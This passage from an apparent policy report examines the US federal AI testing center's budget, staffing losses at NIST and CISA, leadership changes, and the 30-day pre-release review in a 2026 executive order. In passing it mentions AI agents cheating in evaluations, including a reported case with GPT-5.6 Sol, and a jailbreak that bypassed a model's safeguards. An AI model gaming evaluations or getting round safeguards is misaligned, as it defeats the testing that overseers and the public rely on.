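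The House Appropriations Committee passed its fiscal 2027 appropriations bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). NIST's slides list the House figure for its laboratories as $725.4 million, slightly below the president's $729.2 million, so any increase for the center would have to come from money for other laboratory work. In mid-June, NIST still listed the Senate committee stage as in progress.

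Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but on November 8 AP still reported the center's funding as $10 million a year. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps agencies at the previous year's funding rate and stops them from starting new programs. Under such a law, the center would have to wait to hire, even if Congress eventually agreed to the full $28 million.

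### Proposals for a larger center

Several members of Congress want to write the center into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to abolish. An early attempt came in 2024. CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, describes a bill that would have authorized $10 million for NIST to set up such a center, along with a consortium to support it. It did not become law. The proposals made since then are larger:

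| Proposal | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
| President's fiscal 2027 request | $28 million for one year | Before Congress |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft |

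H.R. 9363 has the best prospects of the bills because members of both parties support it. Obernolte and four co-sponsors introduced it on June 18, and the committee voted a week later. The bill would authorize $20 million but not appropriate it, and the president had already requested $28 million.

Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" because the bill gives the center so many duties, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it and said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. At a hearing in July, he repeated that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reports. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

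Transformer gives a different account of why it failed. Citing two people familiar with the discussions, Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule keeps such bills below a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for the center. The House Science Committee's record contradicts part of this account, because it lists amendment 074, to raise the authorization to $100 million, as offered by Obernolte and withdrawn. The minority's record, House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, shows the same.

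The two accounts may still describe the same problem. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said that he favored more money but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He may have expected a figure above the ceiling to block the bill later. If so, Obernolte was really unsure of the right amount, but the ceiling was a stronger reason to give way. The ceiling may also indicate how much House appropriators are prepared to spend in fiscal 2027, though Transformer does not say so.

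The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year for the center, or $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would give the center slightly more than UK AISI has. The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organizations that audit AI models. But the draft would override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found this provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

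OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money and support for the center, according to AP. A developer has its own reasons to want a capable federal tester. A better-staffed office might finish reviews faster, and customers would give more weight to a favorable result from a respected one. Even so, it is unusual for a company to ask the government to spend more on checking its products, and the request suggests that OpenAI does not regard the center as a serious threat, even at several times its present size.

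### How many people work there

The center has no firm public headcount. The closest available figure is Transformer's report that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The budget gives a rough upper limit. At $200,000 a person including overheads, the same assumption as in the earlier testing example, $10 million would pay for 50 people and $15 million for 75, with nothing left for computing. A few dozen is therefore a reasonable guess, not counting anyone on loan from other parts of the government.

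Transformer describes the technical talent among the center's few dozen staff as some of the strongest in Washington. It names Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. AP reports that the center "has experienced departures" but does not say how many. In such a small office, losing two or three experienced testers can stop work in a whole risk area, at least until the center finds and trains replacements.

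Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee in July that it is hard to persuade people to work in government, and harder still to persuade experts in testing and evaluation, who could easily earn more at a private company. He wants the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", in which they work in government for a limited period before returning to industry or research, and said that this "does require resources".

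Tours of duty would bring in people who know how developers currently build and test models. But someone who stays for two years may spend the first few months learning the center's tests and getting a security clearance, and the last few looking for a job, possibly with a developer whose models the center is testing. The center would also need enough permanent staff to keep the tests running as temporary staff come and go.

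In March 2026 the center invited AI experts to express interest in working there, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). NIST has special authority to hire people with critical expertise outside the normal process, but as of a 2024 Congressional Budget Office estimate, that authority was due to expire in 2027.

H.R. 9363 addresses the pay problem for only a few people. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee voted on, would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. Paying all 15 the top rate would cost about $4.5 million, less than a quarter of the authorized $20 million. Other staff would remain on ordinary government terms. Obernolte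 offered an amendment to remove the limit on expert posts but withdrew that as well, because he did not yet know how many experts the center needed.

The higher rate would still be far below what developers can offer, so it would probably matter most to people who are inclined toward public service but have a mortgage to pay, or who would otherwise go to a nonprofit or a university.

### What the center has produced

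The center has tested many models for an office with this budget, but the public has seen only a small part of the results from its more than 40 evaluations. Its best-known reports are about Chinese systems. In late 2025 it published a report that compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and examined the possible effects on national security. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.

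Both of the 2026 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This makes the evaluations easier to carry out and publish, because the center does not need the developer's permission and has no confidentiality agreement that could delay a report. The evaluations also suit an administration that wants to know how far China is behind, but they tell the public little about the American models that most Americans use.

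The center's influence on American models is harder to see. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. This is some evidence of a difference in output, but it doesn't prove one, because developers decide what to include in these reports and the center might share findings about weapons or hacking privately. So little of the center's work on American models is public that outsiders have no good way to judge how productive it is.

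The center also does work besides judging individual models. It has written about how AI agents cheat in evaluations, a problem METR encountered with GPT-5.6 Sol. It signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a memorandum on AI evaluation with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency. Obernolte sees model evaluation as a way to build a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that already oversee particular industries. On this view, the center does not need to examine every release itself. If it develops a reliable way to test a medical chatbot, for example, the health regulator can use the method for years.

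### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the center got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him four days into the job. According to Transformer, people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The episode may have made recruiting harder in a way that higher salaries can't fix. The people best qualified to test frontier models have usually worked for a frontier developer, and they now had reason to think they could lose the job because of which developer it was.

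His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that there was no explanation for his departure. The Commerce Department named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head, according to *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris). Raman was still doing both jobs in November. Because he also runs NIST, which has a budget of more than $1 billion, he can hardly give the center the attention of a full-time director.

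The center's work also became less public. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, without explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The report on GLM-5.2 must have come out after mid-June, so either the halt began very late in June or it did not cover every report on a foreign model. In August, members of Congress started asking about the lack of published assessments.

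Publishing a finished report costs very little compared with the testing behind it, so the halt had nothing to do with a shortage of money. But it reduces the value of the center's spending. Results kept within the government can still lead a developer to fix a flaw or alert officials to a threat, but customers cannot use them to choose a safer model, and other researchers cannot check the method.

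The center's findings sometimes had little influence even inside the government. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities involved, and his office seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Transformer nonetheless describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, in which the evaluations had little influence. More testers would not have changed that, because the center already had the relevant expertise in time and nobody was obliged to consider its findings.

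### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office.

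According to a senior Commerce official in the same story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. That would have been in April, the month the White House removed Burns.

Critics told AP that the move could politicize judgments about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider shift toward treating model safety as a national security issue, which favors secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

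Others told AP that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The Mythos case supports the point about prominence. If test results count for little because the center's superiors don't take part in the decisions, it makes sense to have the center report to someone who does. Kratsios has also said publicly that the center needs more resources. But the administration had requested $28 million months before the planned move, and only Congress can appropriate the money, so the move may add little to the budget.

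The argument about independence is stronger, although the center was not independent before October. The White House had already removed a director and the administration had halted publication while the staff formally worked for NIST. Still, NIST gave them some distance from the White House and an established process for reviewing technical reports before publication. Senior staff who answer directly to the president's advisers have less of both. Moving three people also takes a noticeable share of the leadership out of an office of a few dozen.

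The Super Intelligence Force makes the lines of authority harder to follow. Trump announced it on October 4 to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies, and it reports directly to him and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the center or NIST. The three officials from the center would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross and have Raman as their acting director, while Clayton's group would coordinate AI work across the government.

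The administration's aims for government testing are also unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked AP what role government testing plays if the largest developers are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One possible answer is that only the government can combine a model test with classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers. That would be a reason to keep the center close to the security agencies, but not to withhold results that contain nothing secret.

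H.R. 9363 would settle some of this by law. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. That would give the center much of the access that supporters of the move want, without relocating anyone. The bill would do less to protect the center from political pressure. It sets no fixed term for the director, leaves publication to the director's discretion, and gives the center no power to regulate or enforce anything. It also bars any government from using information that a developer shares with the center to regulate that developer. This should make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means that a serious finding could not lead directly to an order or a fine.

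The bill would also give the center only a temporary legal basis, because the provisions expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, they would lapse about three months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it authorizes money.

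## Budget cuts at NIST and CISA

The US center's $10 million pays for only part of what it uses. The center has a few dozen staff and no laboratories, personnel department or contracts office of its own, so it relies on those of its parent, NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* describes six laboratories, including one for information technology and one for chemical, biological and materials measurement. NIST may already employ someone who can tell the center whether a model's advice on growing a microbe would work. NIST's personnel office also has to process each of the center's new hires, and its acquisitions office has to process each contract for computing.

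The center also needs knowledge from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend essential services. A test can show that a model is able to break into a certain kind of industrial control system, but CISA is better placed to know how many power companies still use that system and how long they take to fix a flaw. In 2026 CISA also began building a classified system for deciding which AI models need government scrutiny, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026).

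Both agencies shrank sharply in 2025. NIST lost about a sixth of its staff and CISA more than a quarter.

### A larger total, a smaller laboratory budget

For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to give NIST $831.9 million, about $325 million less than the year before. Congress enacted $1.847 billion instead, so on paper NIST's budget grew by 60%. Slides NIST published in March and June 2026 show where the money went.

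| Fiscal year (millions of dollars) | Laboratory programs | Earmarked outside projects | Manufacturing programs | Buildings and repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 enacted | 857.2 | 303.0 | 212.0 | 87.8 | 1,460.0 |
| 2025 enacted | 857.2 | 0 | 212.0 | 87.8 | 1,157.0 |
| 2026 request | 707.2 | 0 | 37.0 | 87.8 | 831.9 |
| 2026 enacted | 843.9 | 663.2 | 212.0 | 128.0 | 1,847.1 |
| 2027 request | 729.2 | 0 | 37.0 | 87.8 | 854.0 |
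| 2027 House bill | 725.4 | 274.6 | 212.0 | 87.8 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks, which APS News (2026) describes as unrelated to NIST, made up $663 million of the $690 million increase in the agency's 2026 budget. Members of Congress direct this money to particular projects outside NIST, so the agency cannot use it to pay scientists or buy computing. Most of the rest went to buildings. Funding for the laboratory programs, which pays for NIST's own research, fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6%. The laboratories had received no increase in 2025, so at an assumed 3% inflation a year, their 2026 funding buys about 7% less than their 2024 funding did.

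Official summaries can obscure how much of the funding is earmarked. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* credits the law with $1.25 billion for research advances in fields such as AI and quantum science, but about a third of that was earmarks. MeriTalk reported that an earlier House panel version rejected the administration's cuts and raised NIST's total to $1.28 billion, including $980 million for research. But $273 million of the research money was for community projects, which left $707 million, the same amount the administration had requested.

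Earmarks can also make a cut look bigger than it is. The White House described its fiscal 2027 request as a cut of $993 million, or 54%, because it counted the loss of all earmarks. Without them, the proposed cut is $330 million, or 28%, similar to the one Congress rejected a year earlier. More than half of that $330 million would come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million program that helps manufacturers and has little to do with AI.

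The administration gave two kinds of reasons for cutting NIST. The White House objected to awards for curricula that it said promoted "a radical climate agenda". NIST's submission to Congress focused more on priorities, proposing to shrink or end work such as greenhouse gas measurement and firearm forensics so that the agency could concentrate on critical technologies, including AI. By that reasoning, a smaller NIST could still do more AI work.

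The 2027 figures partly support this. The House bill would give the laboratory programs 14% less than in 2026, yet NIST lists AI among the areas it plans to protect, and the administration wants to expand the center. If the center received its full $28 million from the House sum, funding for the rest of the laboratory programs would fall 16%, from about $833 million to $697 million. The center could then hire more testers, but they would have fewer NIST specialists to consult on questions outside their own field.

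### How NIST lost more than 700 people

In February 2025 the center, then still called the AI Safety Institute, appeared at risk of losing nearly all its staff. Axios (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were bracing for dismissal and that this would leave the institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explains that probationary employees are typically in their first year or two in a job, but can also include recently promoted staff. They are easier to dismiss than longer-serving employees. The institute was little more than a year old, and virtually all its staff were on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, predicted that the layoffs would undermine the government's AI capacity.

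The actual dismissals were much narrower. In early March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor program and that none of the 73 were technical staff.

Dismissals account for a small share of NIST's losses. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used federal personnel data to show that NIST shrank by 17% in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce. More than 700 people left NIST, which completed no formal layoffs. Only about 80 took the deferred resignation offer, which gave employees who agreed to quit several months of full pay, although the data may miss some who accepted. The dismissals and deferred resignations together account for roughly 150 departures, so most of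 the others presumably retired, resigned in the ordinary way or moved to another agency.

A hiring freeze that began in January 2025 then kept most vacancies unfilled. At the science agencies Zhang examined, new employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce. The heaviest losses were in administration and in program management and analysis. For a small testing office, losing administrators can matter almost as much as losing scientists, because new hires cannot start until someone processes their paperwork.

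When staff leave by choice rather than through a formal layoff, managers have little control over which work stops, and those with good offers elsewhere are likely to go first. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people and had 289 in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If 289 is the number left, the laboratory lost almost a quarter of its staff, a larger share than NIST as a whole, although cybersecurity and AI were official priorities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the chief of the laboratory's Computer Security Division and two of the division's group leaders were leaving, along with roughly ten colleagues.

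Congress protected the laboratories' money much better than their staff. The administration's 2026 request would have eliminated 680 posts across NIST, some of them already vacant. Congress rejected nearly all of the proposed cut to laboratory funding, but NIST lost more than 700 people anyway. As the request shows, temporary losses can become permanent, because a budget office can remove a post that has been empty for a year and describe the change as a saving that affects no one.

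Late funding makes it harder to rebuild. Congress passed none of its regular spending bills for fiscal 2025, and agencies ran all year on a stopgap law, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day government shutdown, and Trump did not sign the law that funds NIST until January 23, almost four months into the year. At the end of March, halfway through the fiscal year, NIST's slides still listed its spending plan as under review in the executive branch. A manager waiting for a final budget can extend a contract for a few months but cannot safely promise a specialist a permanent job. Fiscal 2027 funding was also late, with the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) releasing five of its bills on November 12, six weeks into the year.

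### What the losses did to testing

The clearest evidence that the cuts affected testing comes from encryption. NIST and its Canadian counterpart check whether commercial products encrypt data properly before the U.S. and Canadian governments rely on them. Private laboratories test each product, and NIST staff then review hundreds of pages of technical documents, a job that usually went to junior employees. NIST's 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days.

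NIST had nevertheless cut its validation backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, who manages the program, told an advisory board that this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed. NIST hopes automation will eventually reduce the time for a validation to days, but Hawes suggested that building the automation would be difficult with the staff he had.

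The documented effect on AI work is less direct. NIST told Congress that it would spend less in fiscal 2026 on cybersecurity and privacy, and on health and biological measurement, because its workforce had shrunk in 2025. The center tests models in both areas, so it had fewer NIST colleagues to draw on. The cybersecurity program also includes research on how the spread of AI changes security risks. In March 2026 NIST listed cybersecurity among the areas it would protect from that year's budget cut, but this does not replace the staff who had already left.

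No public account links a late or canceled AI evaluation to the staff cuts, and the center continued testing models through 2026. People who knew the division or the institute had predicted that the departures would harm NIST's AI work. Kevin Stine, the Information Technology Laboratory's director, said the constraints were forcing NIST to choose among its activities, but that it would "adequately resource" critical technologies. If he is right, the cuts will mainly harm other work, such as the validation queue.

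### CISA's cuts and rehiring

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, a drop of 28%, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* (2026). More people left during the 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in 2026, which probably explains why lawmakers often say the agency has lost a third of its staff.

Buyouts accounted for much of CISA's staff loss. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that around 600 people accepted a second buyout offer in 2025. Others retired early, lost their jobs or reportedly moved to immigration enforcement. The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649. By December 2025, the agency already had 260 fewer people than the proposed 2,649.

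CISA quickly cut its election security program and effectively closed a division that worked with foreign governments, businesses and states, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. It also dismissed probationary members of its red teams, which simulate attacks on a network to find its weaknesses, Bhakta reports. Their experience would be valuable for judging whether an AI model that breaks into a practice network could do the same to a real one.

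The departure of even one employee can matter. In *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, Greig (2026) names David Stern as the driving force behind a CISA program that warned organizations about ransomware. Much of what a person in such a role knows, including whom to call and which warnings to trust, is not written down.

The White House gave political as well as financial reasons for the cuts. It accused CISA of acting "as a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex", according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. It wanted the agency to return to defending federal networks and working with critical infrastructure operators. It also wanted to merge security adviser roles and programs it considered redundant. Trump had been hostile to CISA since 2020, when the agency contradicted his false claims of widespread election fraud.

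The censorship complaint could explain why CISA's election work ended, but it doesn't explain well why the agency lost red-team members. A buyout open to everyone can also remove people whose work an administration wants to keep. CyberScoop's sources, many of them anonymous, generally thought the agency had become much weaker even at its core tasks, though some saw bright spots. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said that many of the "best and brightest" had left. In August 2026, five House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. They conceded that little was known about the effect on CISA's programs.

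By then the administration had begun to rehire. In June 2026, acting director Nick Andersen announced a plan to fill 329 "mission-critical" posts, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Trump's executive order on AI security had just given him new duties. In MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*, he said the order put "an awful lot of responsibility" on agencies like his and would change the skills they needed. Later that month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted to recruit about 600 people over a year or longer. But the administration's 2027 budget proposal still called for cutting $707 million and nearly 900 more posts from CISA.

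Hiring took months even with political support. Andersen expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of June. In September, about 250 prospective hires were still awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). On November 25, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to add over 400 more in the coming months and had waived its usual hiring limits (MeriTalk, 2026, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). As of a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA's staff was still nearly 1,000 below its January 2025 level. If that figure already included the recent hires, another 400 would make up less than half of the shortfall.

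The government is also recruiting engineers through the US Tech Force, a program run by the federal personnel office that hired nearly 500 people from private companies in less than a year. That is a large group compared with the center's staff, but the White House has not said how many of them went to NIST or CISA, or whether any test AI models. New engineers could fill some of the technical gaps fairly quickly, but they would need longer to acquire the contacts and practical knowledge that CISA lost when its senior staff left. Representative James Walkinshaw, one of the Democrats who requested the investigation, doubts that many former employees will return after officials publicly criticized the agency and pushed people out.

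## The US pre-release review window: 90 days cut to 30

In June 2026 the federal government took on the job of reviewing the AI models with the most advanced hacking abilities before their developers release them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, allows it up to 30 days with each model, while a draft from May would have allowed up to 90. The order provides no new money, and it gives part of the work to CISA, which had lost more than a quarter of its staff the year before.

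The public debate was mostly about the number of days. Since then, the government has delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI by other means and has kept the rules of the review secret. Outsiders know the maximum length of a review but not how long any review has taken.

### How 90 days became 30

In early May, some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not have the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Just Security recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". The draft the White House shared with companies on May 19 was closer to the first idea.

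News reports made the draft sound stricter than it was. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would submit models at least 90 days before release. The full text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gives the period as "up to 90 days", so 90 days was the maximum from the start.

Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the White House planned to announce it, CyberScoop reported. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. According to Gizmodo, he argued that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down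 and help China, and that a voluntary process could later become mandatory. According to other reports, Trump called off the signing because leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign the order and asked for more government oversight of frontier models. But some industry officials wanted to cut the window to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

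The opponents' main gain was the 60-day cut to the review window, and the signed order otherwise differs little from the draft. BGR identifies one other notable change, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The draft already made participation voluntary and ruled out licensing in the same words, though some coverage described the signed order as weaker in several ways.

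### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up the review within 60 days, including a classified way to measure a model's hacking ability and a voluntary framework for giving the government access. The NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, has the most important role because its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

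The order does not assign the testing itself to a particular office. It mentions NIST only as one of the bodies to consult and does not name the US center, although the center has its own testing agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. If the NSA does much of this work, the center's $10 million understates what the government can spend on testing models for hacking ability. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot calculate the real figure.

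A covered model can pass through three stages:

1. The government gets access for up to 30 days.
2. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it has selected together with the government.
3. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30-day window ends when the trusted-partner stage begins, not at general release. The order sets no length for that stage, so general release can come much more than 30 days after the government first gets access. It can also come sooner, because the order says "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum.

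Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An executive order could not easily have required participation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that a president cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties by order without powers that Congress has already granted.

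### The case for 30 days

Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. That works if a developer spends the month before launch running its own safety tests on a nearly finished model and preparing to serve customers, because the government can test at the same time. Few models are likely to sit nearly finished for three months, so a full 90-day review would usually have delayed the release.

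He also argued that few models would need a review. By his account, the White House agreed in discussions that the order should cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and leave out incremental versions. That would help the reviewers as well as the companies, since a small staff could concentrate on a few models a year. But the order does not contain this limit, and whether it applies depends on a classified threshold that the NSA director sets.

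A shorter window also makes developers more likely to take part. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, calls the cut probably a good change, "especially for a voluntary regime", because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A three-month delay would give companies a strong reason not to volunteer. Thirty days is similar to what some opponents of heavier regulation had proposed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers use existing channels to share models with materially new capabilities "a few weeks" before public release.

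### The case for more time

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to identify the risks. Thirty days is too short for some tests, such as the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier. But the short window matters less here than it would in a general safety review, because the order covers only hacking ability. Automated hacking tests can run in days, and METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, which also covers cybersecurity tasks. A team that already has tests, staff and access to the model can probably learn a good deal in a month.

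The time needed to repair software is a stronger reason for a longer window. A model that is good at hacking finds flaws in software that other people depend on. Before attackers get a similar tool, the software's maker has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a patch, and every hospital, bank or water company that uses the software has to install it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to issue a patch before it publishes the details. By that standard, a 30-day window would often close before a patch existed.

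The order partly addresses this through the trusted-partner stage, when defenders can use the model but the public cannot. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check flaws and coordinate patches. A longer trusted-partner stage could restore the repair time lost to the shorter government window. But the order does not guarantee such a stage, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse.

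More time would also help if the testers found a problem in the model itself. A developer that learns on day 25 that its safeguards are easy to bypass has five days to retrain the model, and the testers have no time to check the result. In a voluntary process, the developer decides whether to postpone the launch.

### The window and the pace of releases

Epoch AI found in 2026 that a leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks, or 49 days. The table compares that period with four review windows: the 14 days some in the industry wanted, the 30 days in the order, the 60-day maximum in a November 2026 bill, and the 90 days in the draft. It also gives the average number of models under review at once, calculated as covered models per year times the window in days, divided by 365. The table uses two figures for covered models: 20 a year, the earlier assumption for all frontier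 releases, and four a year, which represents Sacks's narrower reading.

| Window | Share of a leading model's seven weeks | Under review at once, 20 models a year | Under review at once, 4 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 30 days | 61% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 60 days | 122% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 90 days | 184% | 4.9 | 1.0 |

If a 90-day review delayed the launch by its full length, a typical leading model would have lost its lead before customers could buy it. With a 30-day review, it would still have almost three weeks in the lead. This supports the shorter window only if the delay affects some companies and not others. If every rival waits equally long, each model arrives later but the release order stays the same. A company can also train its next model while the government reviews the current one, so a fixed delay need not reduce the number of releases per year.

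The main problem arises when the hold delays some developers but not others. A developer that volunteers can lose its lead to one that does not, and no one in the United States can make a Chinese developer wait. Uneven participation also limits how much a long hold helps defenders. If a company outside the review releases a comparable model after seven weeks, attackers can use that one, and the remaining six weeks of a 90-day hold add little protection.

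Release pace is also a poor guide to how long a review should take, which depends on the tests and repairs needed. A model that can break into power companies does not become safer when a rival overtakes it. The seven-week figure does help to estimate the burden a review places on a developer.

### How long testers had before

Outside testers had often worked with less than 30 days. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. According to the newspaper's sources, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some had less than a week with the later o3 model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. METR acknowledged that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and only with simple set-ups.

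The government's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not clearly promise more time. They gave NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, but that wording doesn't specify a number of days. A full month is a clear improvement for testers over the few days in 2025, but it is short compared with the six months for GPT-4, which could do far less than the models the government now reviews.

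### Two holds in June

The first big test of the new policy happened outside the process the order describes. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Anthropic's American customers lost access too, presumably because the company could not quickly check users' nationalities. The shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on the account; De Mooy gives 19.

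Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says it was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold, although the US center seems to have tested the model a few days earlier.

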